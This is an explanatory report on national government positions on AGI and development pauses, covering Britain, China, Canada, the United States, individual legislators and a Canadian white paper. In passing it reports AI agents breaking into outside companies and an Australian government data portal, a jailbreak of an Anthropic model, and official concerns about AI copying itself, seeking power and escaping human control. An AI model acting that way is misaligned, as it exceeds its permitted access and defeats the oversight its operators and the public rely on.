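# National positions on AGI and the conditions under which states would seek a development pause

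## What is a national position on AGI, and what would a development pause stop?

A national position on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a government's stated view of what should happen with AGI development, together with what the government will do to bring that about. AGI means AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual work. A government might want its own companies to build AGI first, want to require a licence to build it, or want a development pause, which is a temporary stop to specified AI development with stated conditions for resuming.

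The people who wanted a pause mostly addressed AI companies in 2023 and governments by 2026, when some of them ran AI companies. By December 2026, more than twenty national leaders had called for control of the most advanced AI. The United States and China had opened a dialogue but declined to slow down.

### Why the definition matters

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The US administration writes "super intelligence" as two words and uses it for AI in general, so a US document with that phrase in its title may only be about models that companies already sell. "Recursive self-improvement" means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement, and this term probably causes the most trouble in practice.

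Suppose a government announces that it will halt frontier training as soon as any company reaches recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserved the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and said that "we are not there yet". Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, but people still chose most of the goals. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used the same term in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that it "is starting to happen" across the industry. The government would not yet have to halt training under the June definition, but under the September definition it should already have done so.

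A government could also tie its promise to the speed of progress, but it would then have to decide how much of any acceleration to credit to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, cites a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster, which might explain the gain. The post also warns that a loosely worded ban would catch developers' long-standing use of AI to improve AI, along with the much narrower danger of AI systems controlling the development of their successors without practical human oversight.

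### What counts as a position, and how firmly it binds

A position differs from an AI strategy, which is a plan for what a country will get out of AI: data centres, research funding, trained workers and better public services. A government can publish a long strategy without saying whether anyone should build AGI. A law may carry out a position, but many positions never become law, and a law on deepfakes, for example, contains no view about AGI. A position also differs from a negotiating mandate, which is the instruction ministers give their diplomats about what they may offer and must refuse. Governments tend to keep mandates at least partly secret, whereas a position only works if others know about it.

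Positions come in several forms. From the loosest to the firmest:

| Form | What it commits the government to | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's remark | Nothing in law, though other governments may plan around it | Another remark |
| Joint declaration | A political promise to the other signatories | Some embarrassment and lost trust |
| Parliamentary resolution | Usually nothing in law; it records the legislature's view | A new vote, or ministers who ignore it |
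| Statute | Enforcing legal duties on companies and people under its jurisdiction | Repeal or amendment |
| Treaty | Legal duties toward other states, which often need a statute at home before they reach companies | Withdrawal, often after a notice period |

The order of the middle rows is debatable, since a declaration creates expectations abroad and a resolution creates them at home. Treaties are also less permanent than their place in the table suggests. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Anthropic cites as evidence that states can verify limits on a complex technology.

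Governments can also act very quickly under powers they already hold. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. The order bound the company immediately, though the administration had stated no general position on when it would issue such an order.

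### Pause, prohibition and pacing

Four things define any proposal for a development pause: what activity stops, who must stop, for how long, and on what condition the activity resumes.

The effect of a pause depends on which activity it stops. A large training run is the long computation that produces a new model. Automated AI research uses existing models to write code, run experiments and otherwise help design the next model. Release gives customers access. The Commerce Department's order stopped access for some users but left Anthropic free to train. Halting release alone would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company before release. If only training stopped, companies could keep earning revenue from existing models.

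*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes how a government might enforce a halt to frontier training. A company could use its computing power only for inference for outside customers, which means running finished models for them, and any leftover capacity would sit idle. Some progress would still be possible, because companies could generate training data and store it for later, and human engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

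A pause could cover anything from one company to every frontier developer in every country. Anthropic argued in June that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped too. One lab can pause without waiting for the others, but Anthropic thinks that would mostly change who is in the lead.

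A pause is temporary and has a stated condition for ending, whereas a prohibition has no fixed end, though a government may lift it if certain conditions are met. The distinction is less clear when nobody can meet the condition for ending a pause. The administration said that one of the two Anthropic models could return once the company fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round its safeguards. In *AI #173*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that no such fix was possible, because a model good at repairing insecure code necessarily reveals where the code is insecure. If he was right, the order was in effect a prohibition.

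Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project has a wider usage, in which a temporary pause is simply the crudest of four ways to pace, and readers will meet both usages. Its other options show what slowing without stopping could look like:

- Companies must devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves about 5% for making models more capable.
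- Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors estimate the risk that each company is running, and the company must stay under a ceiling. The example the group gives is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which it concedes is enormously high.

Anthropic has since adopted a waiting period like the nine-month one, but much shorter. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account of Amodei's second essay on pacing, the company now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier-advancing model help develop later ones, though the model may do safety work in the meantime. Amodei would like a US law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it. Two governments could therefore both endorse a "waiting period" when one means 14 days and the other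 means nine months.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and held back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. In terms of the four questions, one company stopped two activities, including training for six weeks, and it alone will decide when it has made enough progress to resume.

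### How the demand moved from companies to states

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its web page shows 31,810 signatures. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. The letter specified which activity should stop, who should stop it and for how long at minimum, but it was less definite about the conditions for resuming. It asked the labs to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, but the six months would run out whether or not anyone had learned anything.

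Amodei thinks a six-month pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying them for alignment risk (the risk that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This seems a fair objection to that six-month pause. It is less persuasive against the demand that a pause be verifiable, because verification tools take years to build and developers still lacked them in 2026.

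*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows why the question of a pause was always likely to end up with governments. It describes four versions, from loosest to strictest, of a scheme in which developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, one auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The schemes that rest on agreement between companies may break competition law, because rivals would be jointly deciding to hold back a product, and only a government can remove that obstacle.

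The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence instead of a six-month pause. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it. Companies can pause on their own, but a prohibition needs someone to enforce it, so the demand was in effect directed at states.

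Anthropic asked for less in its June 2026 essay. It wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and said it expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also said a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes two critics. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said Anthropic was asking the government to save people from Anthropic. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought that the company, with a stock market listing ahead, was promoting an option it had no plan to use.

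Marcus's suspicion is harder to apply to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), because so many people from competing firms signed it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed, and the number soon passed 1,200. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. The statement came days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said around then that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

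The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagreed about whether anyone should. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google signatory considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. An OpenAI signatory wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the letter's breadth of support to this separation of preparing from acting. He also quotes a complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who finds the wording far too soft for a technology that some experts think is likely to destroy civilization. A government that adopted the letter's request exactly as written would commit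 to research and diplomacy, but not to any change in the speed of AI development.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and said the slowing should start. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In the same month, a group of national leaders issued their own statement on frontier AI.

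Amodei's November essay to legislators, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out five principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the first reason seems to apply only to a pause that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included every relevant party. Amodei's September essay leaves some room for such a pause, since its escalating series of possible agreements with China ends in a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Governments would do well to answer the same question in their own positions,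 because a state that objects only to pausing alone can still negotiate a joint pause, whereas one that objects to any pause can negotiate only over speed.

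## What do governments now say about AGI and about pausing it?

By early December 2026 the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and Canada had all spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, although President Trump did so partly to dismiss them. None of the four governments had called for a pause. The United States had rejected slowing down, while the other three had neither accepted nor rejected the idea.

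| Government | Names AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement? | Accepts that people could lose control? | Wants binding rules? | Supports an international body? | Position on a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Says "super intelligence", but means AI in general | Trump calls takeover fears a "hoax"; his treasury secretary takes uncontrollable agents more seriously | Does not "mind" unspecified guardrails at home; opposes international ones | No | Rejects slowing down |
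| China | Recursive self-improvement | Yes, in official guidance since 2024 | Yes at home, and officials are studying a broader AI law | Yes: the UN, plus a new organization based in Shanghai | Avoids the question |
| Britain | Recursive self-improvement | Yes | Wants international agreement, but has not said whether it would bind | Has proposed no new body; works through the G20 | Avoids the question |
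| Canada | Not in Prime Minister Carney's reported November remarks | Not explicitly in those remarks | Has promised legislation at home | Wants global "frameworks", but has named no body | Avoids the question |

Leaders' remarks are the basis for many of these entries, so another remark could change them.

### Britain

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out Britain's position before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister. He warned that AI is advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, which he called recursive self-improvement, and said that this would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants other countries to adopt the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

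He was a little less certain in front of the committee. According to Associated Press (2026), he said that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, believes but is not certain that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He also said that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Britain therefore accepts that control could be lost, though the experts advising it are not certain.

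Burnham wants countries to agree urgently on four guardrails, and he hopes the G20 will sign them as a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency in 2027:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
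4. The public can be confident that AI does good, for instance in science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third would give governments better information without limiting what anyone may build. The fourth describes a result that everyone would like, but it is hard to see how an inspector would check it. Only the first could require a developer to stop, depending on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading, a company should not build its next model unless it can show that the model will do what people want, while on a loose reading the company needs an off switch and a monitoring team. Burnham has not said which he means, or what should happen to a developer who fails. A pause would be one fairly natural answer, but the prime minister's published statement does not mention one.

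At home, he mostly made requests of AI developers. He asked them to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Two days earlier, he had spoken with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and asked them how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do about it. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which is meant both to pursue the technology's opportunities and to manage it safely.

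The binding measure in the announcement is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government says it will pass. Providers of essential services such as health, energy and water would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, data centres and managed IT providers would come under the rules, and companies that cut corners would face tougher fines. Burnham linked the bill to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which he said the attackers used AI tools. The bill defends against people who misuse AI, but it would do little about a developer losing control of a model during training, the danger he spent most of his statement on.

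### Canada

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that "the absence of any global governance around AI is an enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop frameworks for it, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*, an AFP report. He said the heads of the leading laboratories agree, and that he had very rarely seen industry leaders warn about their own products.

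Carney listed economic disruption, biological hazards, harm to democracy and human dignity, and unnamed "other factors" as dangers. His reported words do not mention loss of control. AFP's report includes a sentence about AI agents that slip out of their operators' control, but that sentence is AFP's own. Carney may well worry about this too, since he cited the laboratory heads, who often talk about it.

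Carney's requests were modest compared with the risk he described. He said countries should, "at a minimum", develop ways of monitoring AI and share lessons on how to respond to incidents. A government could do both without limiting how fast its companies train models. The day before, he had also discussed a possible framework with China's president, Xi Jinping. *Carney calls lack of global AI rules an 'enormous risk'*, by Yanky Pollak, cites the Canadian account of that meeting, in which both leaders thought cooperation important and dialogue urgent. The account mentions no new regulator or treaty. Pollak writes for Rebel News, a partisan outlet critical of Carney's Liberal government, but on this point he only summarizes the official account.

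Canada set out its domestic plans in its June strategy, AI for All. According to Pollak's summary, the government promised new legislation over five years, stronger protection of personal information and more safety evaluations. It also promised Canadian computing infrastructure and help for businesses that want to adopt AI. Other governments can't tell from these promises whether Canada thinks anyone should build AGI.

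### The United States

The US position is harder to state because President Trump's remarks are not very consistent. In mid-September, just after Amodei published his call to slow down, Trump played down the idea that his administration should intervene and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The same month, he told an audience in Los Angeles by phone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

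By November, Trump's tone had softened. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and CBS asked him whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He answered that the risks were manageable. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, though not ones that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He was also open to working on safeguards with Democrats. Until then he had preferred to let technology companies police themselves. His new position was a real change from September, when he thought his own presence in office was enough, but he did not name any guardrail he would accept.

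He has opposed international control much more firmly. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. At the APEC summit he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. By "superintelligence" he appears to mean AI in general, as his administration usually does, so these remarks do not show what he thinks about building superintelligence in the stricter sense.

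These remarks have different implications for a joint pause. The argument Trump gave CBS is about falling behind China, which does not apply to a pause that China also observes, so it would leave some room for negotiation. His objection to "globalist regulation" would apply to almost any agreement with other countries, even one that held both sides back equally, and would leave very little to negotiate. He has not said which concern matters more to him.

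Other members of the administration sound more worried about controlling AI than the president does. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested future talks with China could cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents. Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement, so the claim rests on Bessent's account of a conversation.

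Chinese regulators place obligations on developers and require security assessments, so Trump's claim that China "has no guardrails" is wrong. It would be closer to the truth to say that China has not announced any intention to slow its frontier developers.

### China

On 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the calls for slower frontier development that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had made over the weekend. The reporter also said that Amodei considered a Chinese lead in AI a danger to US national security. According to the ministry's official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, Guo replied that AI matters for the wellbeing of all humanity and that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development". He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition"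 will only hamper efforts toward sound global governance.

Guo did not say that China would refuse to slow down, though newspapers fairly described his tone when they reported that Beijing was hitting back. Reuters had asked him about a slowdown and a claim that China is dangerous at the same time, and his complaint about confrontation fits the claim better than the slowdown. Amodei's essay also asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that an obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States withholds computing power at the same time.

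When Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify, Guo did not repeat the talk of fear-mongering. He said that because AI is developing "at an incredible speed", it is all the more important to adjust regulation and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*). He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that China supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Both questions gave him a chance to reject a slowdown, but he neither rejected nor accepted one.

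China's state newspapers were blunter. China Daily called the three executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and the Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", as quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. These editorials probably reflect how many officials saw the essay, but a foreign government trying to establish China's position should give more weight to the ministry's words. Even the Global Times argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of loss of control, which assumes that the risk exists.

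Chinese official guidance has described that risk for longer, and in more detail, than most people abroad seem to realize. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces it through successive safety frameworks. In September 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. A year later they added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of their governing principles. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Burnham announced nearly the same principle four months later.

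The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on the day of Guo's first answer. In its Chinese preface, National Technical Committee 260, a standards body that works under the guidance of China's internet regulator, writes that AI has already begun to show self-accelerating momentum through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to be alert to whether the technology's speed and direction could escape human prediction and control. Amodei used the term similarly in September, for something that has started, while Burnham used it for something still to come. If the two governments ever negotiated over recursive self-improvement, they would first have to agree whether to prevent it or contain it.

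China is still unlikely to sponsor a pause. The committee describes preventing risk as the starting point and goal of the whole effort, but it also calls promoting innovation and development the first priority. According to CNA, Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable, and rely on obligations for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. A senior foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law. At the September summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi proposed an initiative for open-source AI and said that China would lead in building an open-source community for the group. Open-source development would be hard to reconcile with a pause, because nobody can recall a model once its developers have published it for anyone to download.

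China is the clearest of the four in wanting international institutions. On 16 July its foreign minister signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, at a ceremony with representatives of 29 countries. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* also lists what Xi promised developing countries over five years: 5,000 places on training courses, centres for applying AI in several regions, and an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries. Xi's four themes included risk-awareness and keeping AI controllable, but his concrete promises are about spreading the technology. A government that hopes to use the new organization to limit frontier development would have to propose that itself.

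### The European Union, France, India, Japan and Australia

For these five, older texts are a starting point but do not establish their positions as of December 2026. The European Union has gone furthest on binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators included unintended problems of control among the risks. France is subject to the act as a member state. All five signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, accepting in general terms that such problems could cause serious harm.

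Both texts predate the 2026 debate about recursive self-improvement, and neither commits anyone to a pause. Australia has more reason than most countries to revisit its view, because OpenAI's agents broke into one of its government's data portals, but we shouldn't infer what it wants now from that breach.

### Legislators who go further

The clearest calls for a pause from people in public office have come from individual legislators. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, shared it and wrote that Congress's top priority must be to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". She added that this could not wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang had asked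 only that the industry act in "meaningfully different" ways from its default path, and he believed a good outcome was possible.

Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. As quoted, she does not say how long the pause should last or what would end it, so legislators who agree with her could still have quite different measures in mind. Senator Bernie Sanders joined the calls for curbs on the same day, citing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. In Britain, Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, has also gone further than ministers.

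None of these legislators can commit a government, but they may matter more in Washington than they did a year ago. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that the Democratic victories and public concern have made safety legislation more likely. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to give the government authority to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. This authority would cover only particular models, and a president who disliked the idea could choose not to use it. Such a law would still give the United States the legal means to impose a pause on its own companies, even if its president opposed one.

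### Has any government called for a pause?

The calls for a pause, or for the power to impose one, in the autumn of 2026 came from legislators, campaigners and company executives. The US, Chinese, British and Canadian governments made no such call in the statements described above. Another of the world's nearly two hundred governments may have made one, since the international press could easily miss a sentence in a small state's speech to the UN.

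The nearest thing to a government call for a pause came at the UN in September, when a group of national leaders spoke out about the race to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023. He welcomed the leaders' "calls for pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. If any of the leaders had asked for a full stop, the institute would probably have mentioned that first.

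## What should a national position on AGI contain?

A complete position answers seven questions, and none of the four governments compared above appears to have published answers to all of them. *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L'Allié, 2025), a white paper written for Canada, comes closer to a complete position than most official documents. AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS), a non-profit founded by Tessari L'Allié, published it in October 2025. The paper sets out what federal leaders should do by the autumn of 2026.

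| Part of a position | Question it answers | Answer in the AIGS white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and scope | Which systems and activities does it cover? | Systems that match or outcompete people in the real world, up to the arrival of superintelligence |
| Risks and timing | What could go wrong, and how soon? | Permanent loss of control, war and mass unemployment; AGI is possible within one to three years |
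| Whether to build AGI | Should anyone build it, and under what conditions? | Leaves this to consultation |
| Measures at home | What will the government itself do? | A task force chaired by the prime minister, stronger infrastructure, plans for lost income tax |
| Requests to others | What should other governments do? | Join global talks and agree on a deal, whose content is open |
| Pause | What would make the government call for one? | Puts a global pause on the agenda for talks, but names no trigger |
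| Review | Who revisits the position, and when? | Names no reviewer and no date |

The paper is the third in a yearly series. The 2023 edition recommended an expert team in the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, and more than $500 million for research on governance and safety, according to AI Safety Gov Tracker's *Governing AI*. It also called on parliament to improve and pass an AI and Data Act, but parliament never passed it. AIGS Canada's *Our Work* claims that the government adopted the top recommendation of both the 2023 and the 2024 papers. By 2025, AIGS no longer thought an expert team was enough and wanted the prime minister to run the response personally, with opposition leaders and provincial premiers involved.

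### How to answer the harder questions

A definition can be based on performance, as AIGS's is, or on danger. The campaign group ControlAI uses danger. Its *Campaign Statement*, which several Canadian parliamentarians support, describes superintelligent AI as systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A performance definition is easier to test before anything goes wrong, but it could miss a system that is brilliant at breaking into computers and mediocre at everything else. A government could reasonably use performance to decide which developers must report to it, and danger to decide what they may not build.

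Officials often prefer to discuss the timing of AGI through scenarios rather than dates. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) offers four, with the caveat that they are not predictions. AI Safety Gov Tracker's *AI and National Security* summarizes a workshop on five scenarios to 2030, run by the Privy Council Office and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. Scenarios help officials think, but other governments need to know which ones a state is preparing for. According to Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, the workshop concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. Canada could include that conclusion in its national position almost unchanged.

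Tessari L'Allié's timeline puts AGI at 2027 and superintelligence at 2029, both with question marks. He says the timing depends on how many technical breakthroughs AGI still needs and whether the current exponential rate of progress continues. Most forecasts leave out what their timing depends on, but including it lets later readers see which evidence should change the dates.

A government can describe the risk in detail and still not say whether anyone should build AGI. In testimony on openparliament.ca, AI researcher Connor Leahy told Canadian parliamentarians that acknowledging the danger is a first step towards outlawing it and makes negotiations possible. That may be true, but Britain and China have both acknowledged that people could lose control, and neither has said whether it wants AGI. Another witness, before the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons, asked the government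 both to publicly recognize superintelligence as an extinction risk and to begin negotiating an international prohibition.

Requests to other countries work best when paired with measures at home, because other governments can easily object to a request that the requesting government won't follow itself. Emerj's *AGI Governance* describes one such pair from Asanga Abeyagoonasekera of the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers. He wants the US Congress to license AGI development and the State Department to request a UN General Assembly session on governing it. Governments sometimes treat international action as a precondition for domestic action. The Logic's *Champagne explores Canadian AI safety institute, touts country’s role on transformative technology* reports that François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, did not rule out licensing but said it would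 require international coordination. A licence meant to protect Canadians from models trained abroad does require that coordination, but Canada can license training within its borders through its own law.

### Does every responsible path need a global deal?

In the white paper, Tessari L'Allié argues that the decision to pursue AGI "should involve extensive public, scientific, and international consultations" because AGI would reshape everyone's life, would probably cause several crises at once and might escape human control permanently.

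This seems right but incomplete, because the three groups can answer different questions. Scientists can estimate how likely people are to lose control of AGI. The public can say how large a chance of that it would accept in exchange for benefits such as much faster medical research. Other governments can say what they would sign. The paper doesn't separate these questions or say who decides if the answers conflict. It refers to a "collective desire to proceed" without explaining how anyone would recognize one. It also doesn't say what developers should do in the meantime. Without an interim limit, they could finish AGI while the public is still discussing whether to allow it.

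Canada has since held a quick consultation on its AI strategy. Over 11,300 people took part in the 30-day online exercise, according to the government's summary, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). AI Safety Gov Tracker lists the consultation's eight priority areas, and whether to build AGI is not among them. The resulting strategy, AI for All, came out on 4 June 2026, more than eight months after the government announced the consultation. None of the six pillars that Canada's industry ministry (ISED) lists in *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* is about AGI. AIGS had warned in October 2025 that governments might have less than 18 months to put global solutions in place. A consultation and strategy on AGI that took as long would have used nearly half of that time before any negotiation with other countries.

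The second step is that countries that pause alone "will be at the mercy of those who don't". This is a serious worry for a country with a leading developer, and *Pacing the Frontier* made the same point about companies. How serious it is depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. The Business Times reported that Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He accepted the delay anyway, so it is evidently possible to pause alone for a short time.

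For Canada, though, the argument hardly applies. The white paper says that Canada is unlikely to build AGI first. If Canada banned frontier training, it would be at the mercy of American and Chinese developers, as it is today. A better objection is that a lone Canadian pause would achieve very little. One participant in a private meeting in Ottawa thought that nothing would change if Carney called for a pause, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

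The paper therefore concludes that "every responsible path forward on AI requires a global deal", but Tessari L'Allié counts everything from a statement of shared principles to globally enforced restrictions as a deal. If a statement of principles is enough, the claim is nearly trivial, because governments have already signed several. If he means something binding, his own list of approaches contains exceptions. Nations could regulate the developers on their territory or buy board seats at foreign ones without a treaty. The first company to build AGI safely could also use it to police everyone else's AI, which he calls a pivotal act.

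The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a more developed exception. In its Plan B, the US government lacks a strong international agreement, so it builds a lead of at least a year and then uses that lead for automated alignment research. The plan also involves sabotaging AGI projects that won't cooperate, including Chinese ones. Plan B therefore refutes the white paper only if sabotage can be responsible. Most other governments would probably say it can't, since they would bear the risk of a conflict they had no say in.

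Avoiding both racing and sabotage requires an agreement among the states that host frontier developers, which could be just two or three states at first. A government that insists on a global deal may wait for signatures that make little difference to safety.

### When would other governments believe it?

Promises in speeches are easy to make, so other governments look for a reason to take them seriously. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, offers one for military crises. In his model, two leaders confront each other in public, and each can attack, escalate or back down at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers political damage, called the audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on. Since a bluffer has good reason to back down early, a leader who doesn't back down reveals something about how much the issue matters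 to her.

Suppose a prime minister says on television that she will close any data centre that trains a frontier model without a licence. If she then lets a company train one without a licence, the opposition will replay the clip until the next election. If the company's home government expects this, it has more reason to believe her.

The evidence for this mechanism is fairly weak, however. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) found hardly any sign of it in crises since 1945. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would limit their options, and voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier speech. Audience costs mattered a little in a few cases where the public already wanted a hard line. By analogy, voters would punish the prime minister for leaving the data centre open mainly if they already wanted it closed, so winning over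 the public would do more for her credibility than stronger wording. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) finds that higher audience costs do help countries stand firm, but also encourage them to start disputes. All of this research is about military threats and may not carry over neatly to AI.

A leader can also fail to keep a sincere promise. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a game at two tables. The leader negotiates with foreign governments at one and with her own parliament, ministries, parties and interest groups at the other. Putnam calls the agreements that would win approval at home the leader's "win-set". Governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, and a leader who promises something outside her own will break her word without meaning to.

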